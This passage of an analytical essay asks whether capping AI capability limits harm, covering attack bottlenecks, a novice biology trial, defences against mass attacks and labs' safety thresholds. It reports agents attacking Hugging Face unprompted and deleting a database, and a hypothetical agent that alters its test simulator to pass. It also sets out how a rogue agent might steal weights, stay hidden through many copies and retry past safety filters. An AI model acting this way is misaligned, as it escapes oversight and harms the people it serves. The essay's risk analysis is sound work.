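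value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In Kremer's model, a zero on any task makes the whole product worthless. Kremer also assumed that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker, according to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*.

That assumption doesn't fit all work. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Garett Jones also describes "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers achieve as much as one excellent worker. In scam compounds, sending the opening messages is foolproof work, while the final stage is O-ring work. Large numbers of mediocre agents can take over the foolproof work but add much less to the O-ring work.

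Agents can still help indirectly with steps they cannot do themselves. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show that when machines take over some tasks, a worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. A hacker who divides 40 hours equally among four tasks could spend all 40 on the hardest one if agents did the other three. They conclude that the average share of tasks open to automation is a poor guide to automation's effects, because the structure of the bottlenecks matters more. An agent that can do nine of an attack's ten steps may therefore be nearly useless or very dangerous, depending on whether the attacker can do the tenth.

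The order of the steps also matters, because each handover between a person and a machine takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) makes this argument about ordinary jobs. If each handover takes an operator five minutes, then over 1,000 attacks, one handover per attack takes 83 hours and five take more than 400. Agents save him the most time when the steps he must do himself are consecutive.

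In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. A business needs every link in its chain to work, so an attacker can harm it by breaking only one, as happened at Colonial Pipeline.

### Finding the costly stages of a cyberattack

At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looked for the stages where AI would help attackers most. They used a standard division of an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and worked in four steps:

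1. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware.
2. They used records of real break-ins and experts' estimates to find the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort and knowledge.
3. They selected tests of the skills needed at those stages.
4. They proposed a score for how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs.

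The method focuses on the expensive stages of an attack. If an attack costs $10,000 and $7,000 of that is for writing the code, an agent that wrote the code for free would save the attacker 70%, while one that did $1,000 worth of research on the target for free would save 10%.

In the researchers' own trial, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges. They judged that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale. The score is weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies.

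Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it is a significant hurdle for the attacker. Cheaper computing can remove such a hurdle, but it can't get an agent through a step that the agent is unable to do at all. The framework also leaves out some of these steps. The techniques it lists for the last stage are all ways of copying data out of a network, and don't include getting paid or damaging machinery.

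### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has several bottlenecks at once because the work is physical, slow and hard to check. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots could help beginners do this work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants had to teach themselves five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

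The researchers randomly assigned people to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial can't show whether AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

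People with AI did somewhat better on smaller measures. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others. A statistical model the researchers fitted afterwards estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies, but the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

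Participants could repeat each task as often as they liked, so the trial also tested persistence. After eight weeks, 94% were either nowhere near a complete result or one task short of it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how the work should look. The models also made frequent mistakes on the DNA assembly task, and a novice may not know enough to spot the errors. The same generation of models looked much stronger on written questions. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

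The hands-on work was difficult but not a complete barrier, since nine of the 153 still succeeded without a teacher. If 20 such novices worked independently, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. However, an operator can't copy people the way he can copy agents. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate. Hong and colleagues caution that the trial doesn't show that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project, and that newer models or automated equipment might help more.

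A large improvement in laboratory skill might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as successful. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it is consistent with an attack having several obstacles besides laboratory skill.

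### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had far more resources than those students. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult made and released large amounts of material that it hoped would cause mass casualties. The material apparently harmed nobody, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek relies heavily on *Aum Shinrikyo*, for which Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed former leaders of the cult.

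The cult most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful strain. It avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that police would trace the purchase, and its chief biologist knew about viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Members also released the material even though mice had shown no ill effects in one test. Bleek thinks that even if the cult had overcome these problems, several others would probably have defeated it, so repeating the same process would have achieved little.

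Richard Danzig, who led the interview study, said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He considered chemical weapons more accessible to people with suitable training, and the cult killed people with them.

Bleek warns against concluding too much from one bizarre group, whose bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the work did. He knows of only one other attempt of this kind outside governments, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who had the training and access that the cult lacked.

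A knowledgeable adviser might have warned the cult about some of its errors. An expert-level model could conceivably do the same for a future group, but a thousand copies of a model that didn't recognise the errors would all give the same bad advice. The case for a capability ceiling is therefore stronger in biology than in fraud.

### From a break-in to money or damage

In early 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, according to TechInformed. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The report also said that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

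Much of that assessment is now out of date. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network, the Cairn agents worked for almost a day on each successful break-in, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Weaker agents still can't complete long attacks, but the best ones sometimes can.

None of those cases shows an agent completing the work that follows a profitable break-in. The South Korean group that used ARTEX sped up its break-ins but persuaded only one victim to pay.

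Laundering is another limit, because it depends on people who will lend their names or carry cash. The scam division in the earlier example, whose 261 workers all ran agents, took money from about 9,800 victims a month. If banks closed every account after one payment, the division would need 9,800 new account holders a month, or nearly 120,000 a year.

Cryptocurrency would avoid most of those accounts. The division would take in $1.2 billion a year, about 7% of what Chinese-language laundering networks handled in 2025, and those networks could perhaps absorb it. A sudden theft of the same size would probably be harder to hide, because investigators can follow payments on the blockchain, as they did with most of the Colonial ransom.

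The need to launder stolen money limits what criminals earn more directly than what victims lose. Victims may never get their savings back, even if the money is sitting in a frozen criminal account. Attackers who want destruction can skip laundering. NotPetya, a program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, looked like ransomware but wiped computers around the world. A White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion. The case shows that a catastrophic attack doesn't require laundering money, but NotPetya's makers were experts, so it doesn't show that beginners could carry one out.

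A crude attack can stop a service much more easily than it can damage the machines that provide it. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and its makers needed detailed knowledge of that plant's equipment. An attacker working remotely may not see whether a command has worked, and operators who notice something wrong can disconnect the network or take manual control.

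### What an agent would need to last

An agent pursuing its own aims would have to keep running after people noticed it. It would need to pay for computers or steal time on them, and to fix its own mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on a model that OpenAI controlled, so the company could cut them off.

To avoid that, an agent would need a copy of its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Stealing them from a company's guarded servers could be a bottleneck, since failed attempts would alert the company. The agent wouldn't need to steal them if the model were freely downloadable.

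The agent must stay hidden every day. If defenders have a 1% chance of finding it each day, it has about a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. If a hundred copies each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one survived would be about 92%, so running many copies could make up for a lack of skill at this step. But copies that use the same hiding places and leave the same traces wouldn't be independent, and finding one might lead defenders to the rest. A rogue agent may also have no human partner to hire a launderer or rent a building, unless it can persuade someone to help.

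### The theoretical case that catastrophe needs competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that an agent with a badly chosen goal is dangerous because of "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". In their model, a designer's real preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a simplified score, or proxy, that depends only on outcomes. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

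Their example is an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is scored on preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. A very capable agent might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that its code still passed. This would raise its score but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain if the agent is to perform safely:

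information ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D

Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures the gap between safe performance and the performance of an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the maximum performance is 1, the safe level is 0.5 and an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal reaches only 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

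That amount is reachable, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing one outcome could take terabytes and a safe plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that safe goals are practically impossible to specify depends on these estimates.

The result also assumes that the agent knows its environment and that its goal stays fixed. Knowing how good one outcome is must not help predict how good another is, though a second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes. Whether an outcome is achievable must also be unrelated to whether it is desirable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers might avoid the problem if they kept correcting the goal as the agent worked.

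Under these conditions, they write, "simple or random behavior is safe". This does not show that mediocre agents are safe, because the safe baseline is an "uninformed" policy, one that contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and stay there. An agent that can try stolen passwords on a thousand firewalls already has a great deal of information about the world, even if its code is poor.

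The baseline is also safe partly by definition. Marklund and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe no higher than the average result of the best uninformed policy, so that policy can't count as catastrophic. An average can also hide rare disasters. If a policy causes a disaster once in a million runs and otherwise does well, its average is excellent, yet a million independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

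The theory models one agent and no criminals. A million copies could be treated as a single agent, but its safety would then depend on what the copies could do together, regardless of each copy's skill. Marklund and colleagues say a random agent would have little chance of getting a harmful change to the grid's software accepted. That assumes someone reviews the changes, but the agents that deleted a student database and caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon evidently got past whatever review there was.

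A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, gives some support to capability limits. Even when very little is known about the designer's wishes, some proxy and some level of constraint let an agent do better than the uninformed baseline. But the theorem doesn't identify that level or suggest that it lies just below human expertise. The paper therefore supports limiting powerful agents whose goals might be wrong, but it gives no assurance of safety against a criminal running thousands of weaker agents.

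### Buying, hiring and going around

An attacker who can't do a step may be able to pay someone who can. Ransomware affiliates and Lapsus$ have done this, and the operator of weak agents can use the same markets.

He also needs to pay specialists only for victims valuable enough to justify the fee. Suppose agents break into 100 companies at $50 each, and he then pays an expert $5,000 to go deeper into the most valuable one. The total is $10,000, or $100 per company. But the expert can work on only so many networks, so the number of serious attacks would grow only as fast as the expert could work, however many companies the agents broke into.

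Going around a bottleneck can take even less effort. The firewall attacker moved on when a network was hard to break into, and Aum turned to chemical weapons when its biological work failed. Switching targets works well for cumulative harm, because one small shop is much like another. Single-event harm more often depends on reaching a particular company, and few companies are as central as Change Healthcare. But a central company may have a poorly secured point of entry, as Change did.

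Some bottlenecks are harder to remove with money. Nobody openly sells enriched uranium, and each person an attacker hires could go to the police. Money also helps less when the buyer can't judge what he is buying. A novice can buy a stolen password with some confidence because he can test whether it opens the account. He has no such test for a specialist's claim to know how to make a weapon. Aum's leaders kept paying for years for work that produced nothing.

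## How well defences absorb large numbers of attacks

Defenders can create a bottleneck on purpose, as a bank does when it freezes an account after one suspicious transfer. Other defences may work well against a few attempts but weaken as the number grows.

Filters block attempts that look malicious and let the rest through. Fixes remove the weakness itself, for instance by patching faulty software or requiring a second proof of identity at login. In human review, a person looks at each suspicious case. The table compares the three in a hypothetical organisation whose filter stops 99% of attempts. Its staff can check 1,000 cases a day without error, and any cases they don't have time to check get through.

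| Defence | Get through out of 1,000 attempts a day | Get through out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 10 | 100 |
| Fix | 0 | 0 |
| Human review | 0 | 9,000 |

Many organisations use a filter to decide which cases staff should review. If the number of attempted attacks rises tenfold, the number of cases sent to staff also rises about tenfold, so a filter only delays the point at which they fall behind.

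### Filters

If a fixed share of attacks succeeds, the number of successes grows in proportion to the number of attacks. For example, at the rate measured for the Storm spam network, sending ten times as many messages would have brought in about 280 attempted purchases instead of 28.

Filters can fail more abruptly against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic as Mirai did. Suppose a site can handle 100,000 requests a second, its real visitors send 50,000, and its filter removes 99% of junk. If attackers send 2 million junk requests a second, 20,000 get through and the site stays up. If they send 20 million, 200,000 get through and the site goes down, although the filter still removes 99% of junk.

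Between June 12 and 26, 2026, attackers made more than 81 million login attempts on Microsoft accounts and got into 78 of them at 64 organisations, or about one account per million attempts, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Azure’s CLI target of automated password spray attacks*. The share of attempts that succeed is probably not fixed, however. Collins (2026) reports in *81 million login attempts hit Microsoft 365 accounts* that the attackers exploited badly configured rules about when a login needs a second proof of identity, so most attempts probably had no chance, while a few accounts were easy to enter. More guesses at the same accounts would have gained little, but guesses at ten times as many accounts might have found ten times as many such mistakes.

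The share of attacks a filter stops can also change. When the password guessing resumed in July at about 1.5 million attempts a day, the attackers spread it over roughly 12,800 internet addresses and made only about 900 attempts from each, according to Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP*. ARTEX sends labels that can identify it, but its users can change them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports more than 130 variants of the program by November.

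High volume can also make an attack easier to recognise. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese article on Microsoft's analysis of ARTEX, describes bursts of traffic at machine speed as the most reliable sign of ARTEX. An attacker can change a label in seconds, but can hide a burst only by slowing down or paying for more addresses.

### Fixes

Storm-0940, the China-aligned group behind the attack on ConnectWise's customers, used ARTEX to guess passwords in October 2026. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes more than 151,000 failed logins to 327 accounts at eight organisations in five days, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Microsoft saw no successful logins and no changes to the organisations' directories, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks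 on US Supply Chains*.

The speed gained the group almost nothing because the accounts locked, and ten times as many attempts would have run into the same locks. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts. The average account was tried more than 460 times, but if the other 2% of attempts were genuine guesses, the agents had only about nine per account.

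The case is weaker evidence that requiring a second proof of identity stops attacks, because the agents may never have guessed a password correctly and so never faced that check. Eight organisations are a small sample, and Microsoft has an interest in showing that its login system withstood the attacks.

Elsewhere the same group got in with the credentials that ConnectWise's backup apps used to enter customers' systems, so it didn't need to guess. Customers had already approved these apps, which sign in automatically and so don't give a second proof of identity. The agents used four of the credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 customers, and the sign-ins succeeded at more than 300 of them. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't mean the attackers took data.

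Thieves can also steal a session token, which a website gives a browser so that its user doesn't have to log in again. The thief then skips both the password and the second check. *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign with 497 successful sign-ins and more than 200,000 failures, or about one success in 400. Access rules blocked 1,052 attempts from one of the addresses the attackers used, all at four organisations with strict policies. The other organisations could have used the stricter rules too, but evidently did not have them in force.

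### Patching against exploitation

A patch protects an organisation only once someone installs it, and attackers often move first. The Iran-aligned group Earth Vetala scanned for a flaw in Ivanti software within days of its disclosure, according to SMBtech. THE Journal's *Fast-Moving Ransomware, Router-Based Espionage Threats Target Education and Small-Office Organizations* (2026) reports that the ransomware group Storm-1175 has exploited some flaws a week before their disclosure. These are individual cases, so they don't show how long attackers usually take.

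Patching late may not remove an attacker who is already inside. After breaking in, Storm-1175 creates new administrator accounts, which would still work after the victim fixed the original flaw. Microsoft has also seen it use administrator rights to change firewall settings so it could control more machines remotely.

Faster exploitation increases exposure proportionally more for companies that patch quickly. Suppose attackers currently start using a flaw two days after its disclosure. A company that patches in three days is exposed for one day, and a company that takes 30 days is exposed for 28. If agents let attackers start immediately, the first company's exposure triples to three days, while the second's rises only to 30. The main danger to slow companies is that agents can attack more of them before they patch.

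Software developers usually keep a newly found flaw secret until they have a patch, but AI is undermining that practice too. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, argues that secrecy is pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because somebody else may publish the same flaw the next day. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* describes his view and says that developers now sometimes receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

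### Human review

The best evidence of overloaded reviewers comes from people who mean no harm. Many software projects invite strangers to report security flaws, and some pay for the reports through a bug bounty. One of these projects was curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations.

Curl's bug bounty programme ran from April 2019 to January 2026, paid out more than $100,000 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities, according to the Czech article *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení* on Root.cz. Until about 2024, more than 15% of the reports were valid, so the maintainers read fewer than seven for each vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5% were valid, so they had to read more than 20. Much of the increase came from people submitting AI-written reports that looked professional but described faults that didn't exist.

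In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours and 20 in the first weeks of the year, none of which described a real vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, then ended payments for reports to remove the incentive. Submissions fell sharply, as expected from the break-even reasoning.

By spring, the worthless reports from weak agents had disappeared, but good ones, almost all written with AI help, were arriving faster than ever and filling the reviewers' time instead. Stenberg (2026) estimates in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better ones take longer. At half a day each, 20 reports would take one person two working weeks. Fixing a flaw is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed it.

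Other projects have had similar trouble:

- HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports, stopped accepting new ones for its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026. The programme had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012.
- Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports.
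- Google paused payments for flaws in its open-source software in October because its staff could not keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI submissions hit the largest projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. Well-known projects may attract more people hoping for money or credit. Overload also drives away the reporters that projects most want to keep. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, told Help Net Security that he can't see himself continuing to send his best work to some programmes, because they no longer distinguish him from people with no record.

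GitHub, a site where developers share code, now makes reports harder to submit by requiring a working demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw. This should stop weak agents better than strong ones, because an agent that can't test its own findings can't easily produce a demonstration.

Security staff who watch a company's network have the same limited capacity. If 1,100 alerts arrive each day and the staff can check 1,000, after a month the backlog is 3,000 and new alerts wait three days to be checked. Checking Storm-0940's failed logins one at a time, at a minute each, would have taken more than 2,500 hours, over a year's work for one person, so the accounts had to lock automatically.

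AI could increase defenders' capacity, but so far its clearest successes are in finding flaws. CrowdStrike says it has used AI to find thousands and report them to software makers. Microsoft has a system in which more than 100 agents look for flaws, debate them and prove that an attacker could use them, according to the newsletter *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*. A proof saves a reviewer much of the checking, but somebody still has to write, test and install the fix. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty used to spend about 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, a split that makes less sense when finding them costs little.

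### Why noisy attacks can still succeed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that attack programs built on AI agents "trade stealth for speed". They send heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find, which makes them easier to detect, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The agency warned that future programs may be quieter.

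Detection helps only if someone responds in time. Some ARTEX attacks took less than three hours. In one, an agent searched GitHub for exposed passwords and keys, found one, and within five minutes was taking data from a company's cloud storage for secrets. A security team that checks alerts within four hours would have seen such attacks only after they had succeeded. By contrast, even an overworked team at Change Healthcare would have had nine days to act if it had noticed the attackers.

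Defenders therefore need responses that work without a person, such as locking an account or disconnecting a machine. They can also set traps. Microsoft recommends fake systems and passwords that no honest user would touch, deliberately slow replies, and planted evidence that makes an agent stop by convincing it that it has already succeeded. @IT reports that these measures reduced attack traffic and gave accurate warnings. Traps may work especially well against many copies of one model, since a trap that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. However, automatic responses sometimes lock out real employees, and an attacker who only wants disruption might trigger them on purpose.

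### Finding the weakest organisation

An attacker who tries thousands of organisations can look for the ones with the weakest defences, so the average defence matters less to him than if he tried only one. Suppose one company in 100 has left a way in. He should find about ten among 1,000 companies. If better security halves the share to one in 200, he should find about five, and the chance that he finds at least one is still above 99%.

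That improvement greatly reduces cumulative harm, since it halves the number of victims. It does much less to prevent single-event harm if any one of the weak companies could cause it. Most companies are too small to do so, but suppliers are the exception. ConnectWise's customers may have had good defences, but they had given its apps access to their systems, so the attackers only needed to get past ConnectWise. Microsoft wrote that most of Storm-0940's targeting "wasn't successful", yet the group gained lasting privileged access "at many organizations in a brief time", according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*.

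### Are the known defences enough?

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against hackers, thinks the methods for stopping these attacks already exist. He told ABC News, in a report carried by the radio station WOKV, that AI tools use the same weaknesses as human hackers, only faster and against more targets, "so, we know how to defend against this stuff". Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) supports his view, finding that attackers use the program to speed up work they already did. The locked accounts also support it, as does Amazon's observation that the firewall attacker gave up on well-defended networks.

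Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, told ABC News that companies have built up a "vulnerability debt" of unfixed flaws and that some haven't taken basic precautions. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025) gives figures consistent with this. A third of the incidents Microsoft studied began with neglected weaknesses, such as unpatched websites and exposed remote access. More than 97% of attacks on accounts relied on guessing passwords. Requiring a second proof of identity mostly defeats these attacks, but many organisations have accounts without that protection.

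These figures cover only incidents, and careless organisations are bound to be overrepresented among victims, so the figures can't show what share of all organisations lack basic protection. Still, in two weeks the June password campaign found 64 organisations with a gap in their protection, counting only the part of the internet that Huntress can see.

Meyers and Valadon, who both work for companies that sell security products, disagree less than they seem to, because Meyers describes what a well-run organisation can do and Valadon describes what many organisations have done. If Meyers is right about the methods, weak agents can harm only organisations that haven't applied them, and the total damage depends on how many of those remain and how quickly they catch up. A capability ceiling would do little to protect these organisations, because existing agents can already find the gaps in their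 defences. It would do more for well-run organisations, whose defences an expert-level agent might get past by finding unknown flaws.

Defenders may find it hardest to catch up on accounts that belong to software. Microsoft found the worst gaps in protection there, since a program can't approve a login on a phone. Every AI agent that a company connects to its systems needs such an account, so the number of poorly protected accounts may grow even as companies secure their staff's accounts.

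## What capability tests leave out

To enforce a capability ceiling, a regulator would need tests that show which agents fall below it. AI companies already use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these tests measure how difficult a task an agent can complete, and few measure how often an agent succeeds on a fixed budget, how much retries help, or what a thousand instances could do together.

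### What the usual scores mean

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI agents. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an agent try the same tasks. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measure uses only the person's time, and the agent may need ten minutes or most of a day.

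An attacker may accept a success rate much lower than 50%. Suppose an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. It would then succeed at 10% of nine-hour tasks and 1% of 99-hour tasks. An attacker who could easily retry might therefore use this "one-hour" agent for work that takes a professional more than two weeks. This holds only if the same pattern continues far beyond one hour, and if the agent fails by chance rather than because it cannot do the task.

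The usual score on a hacking test is the share of challenges solved. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI attributed much of its models' recent progress to their working longer without help, which Axios linked to brute-force attacks. The two percentages don't show how much of the gain came from longer runs or what each solved challenge cost.

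Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage hacking operations, and the model tried each one five times. With the access Anthropic gives to approved security testers, it completed 34 of the 50 trials, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). It must therefore have completed at least seven of the ten challenges, and it may have completed all ten. An attacker would want to know whether the other three were beyond the model however often he tried, and the total doesn't show that.

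Retries also matter for safeguards. When Anthropic applied the filters meant for customers approved only for defensive work, the filters blocked 46 of the 50 trials and the other four succeeded. If each try had an independent 8% chance of success, 28 tries would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic keeps these customers' data to look for misuse, so it would have about 27 opportunities to notice and close the account.

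### Two agents with the same budget

Suppose two agents attempt the same job. Agent A succeeds in 60% of tries, at $100 a try, and agent B in 5%, at $1 a try. A scores far higher on a test of skill, but B gets about eight times as many successes per dollar. With $10,000, A makes 100 tries and succeeds about 60 times, while B makes 10,000 tries and succeeds about 500 times.

B keeps this lead only while failures cost next to nothing. If each failure costs the attacker a further *c* dollars, the cost per success is:

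A: (100 + 0.4*c*) ÷ 0.6

B: (1 + 0.95*c*) ÷ 0.05

A and B cost the same per success when *c*, the loss from each failure, is $8. A scammer who lost a $70 fake profile with every failure would pay about $213 per success with A and $1,350 with B. B also stops being cheaper if a person has to spend more than $8 worth of time checking each result, which is a little under ten minutes at $50 an hour.

If one failure ends the attempt, spending more can't improve B's chances. An attacker with a single target and a single try has a 60% chance of success with A and a 5% chance with B. With 100 targets and one try at each, A would succeed against 60 on average and B against five. The attacker would have spent only $100 on B, but couldn't use the rest of the budget because there would be no targets left to try.

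Many real targets fall between these extremes, because defenders notice some failures and miss others. Suppose that they shut the attacker out for good after a certain share of his failed tries, and that he otherwise keeps trying. If tries are independent, his chance of succeeding before they shut him out is

success rate ÷ (success rate + failure rate × share of failures that lead to a lockout)

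| Share of failures that lead to a lockout | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 84% |
| 10% | 94% | 34% |
| All | 60% | 5% |

When the share rises from 1% to 10%, A loses about six percentage points and B loses about 50. Testing without defenders therefore overstates B's performance far more than A's.

### What the company thresholds count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written a framework with thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), and Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026).

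| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Help a novice create a known threat | Skill given to a novice |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Help an expert develop a new threat, or complete the whole process of making one without human help | Expert-level ability |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove what keeps attackers from scaling up | Scale |
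| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Attack many well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Expert-level ability |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Professional skill |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Automate AI research completely | Expert-level ability and speed |
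| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Skill given to a novice |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Expert-level ability |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Commit sabotage from a trusted position | Access, with moderate skill |
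| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Expert-level ability, cost and speed |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources do severe harm | Help for poorly resourced actors |
| Google, cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Not specified |
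| Google, harmful manipulation | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Persuasive skill |
| Google, AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially, or replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost | Speed; expert-level ability and cost |

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is the only one based mainly on scale. A model meets it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI describes the danger as "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". A model can qualify by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Neither describes the firewall campaign, in which weak passwords were enough.

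*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on GreaterWrong, calls this threshold vague and objects that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. OpenAI's wording, "including by automating", allows for other ways of scaling up, but evaluators still have no figure to test against, such as a number of attacks or a price for each.

OpenAI also addresses scale in autonomous replication and adaptation, a research category that it studies but doesn't yet track. The category covers a model that can copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources to "maintain and scale its own operations". The model must also be able to commit crimes that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". Unlike the California and New York laws, OpenAI adds many smaller harms together here.

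OpenAI will track a danger only if it is measurable, meaning that the company can build or adopt a test that closely follows the potential for harm. Harm from large numbers of weak agents may not qualify simply because nobody has built a good enough test. A throughput test could therefore change which dangers OpenAI tracks and how it scores them.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, depends on expert-level ability, regardless of the number of agents. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI may drop the clause on scaling when it revises the framework.

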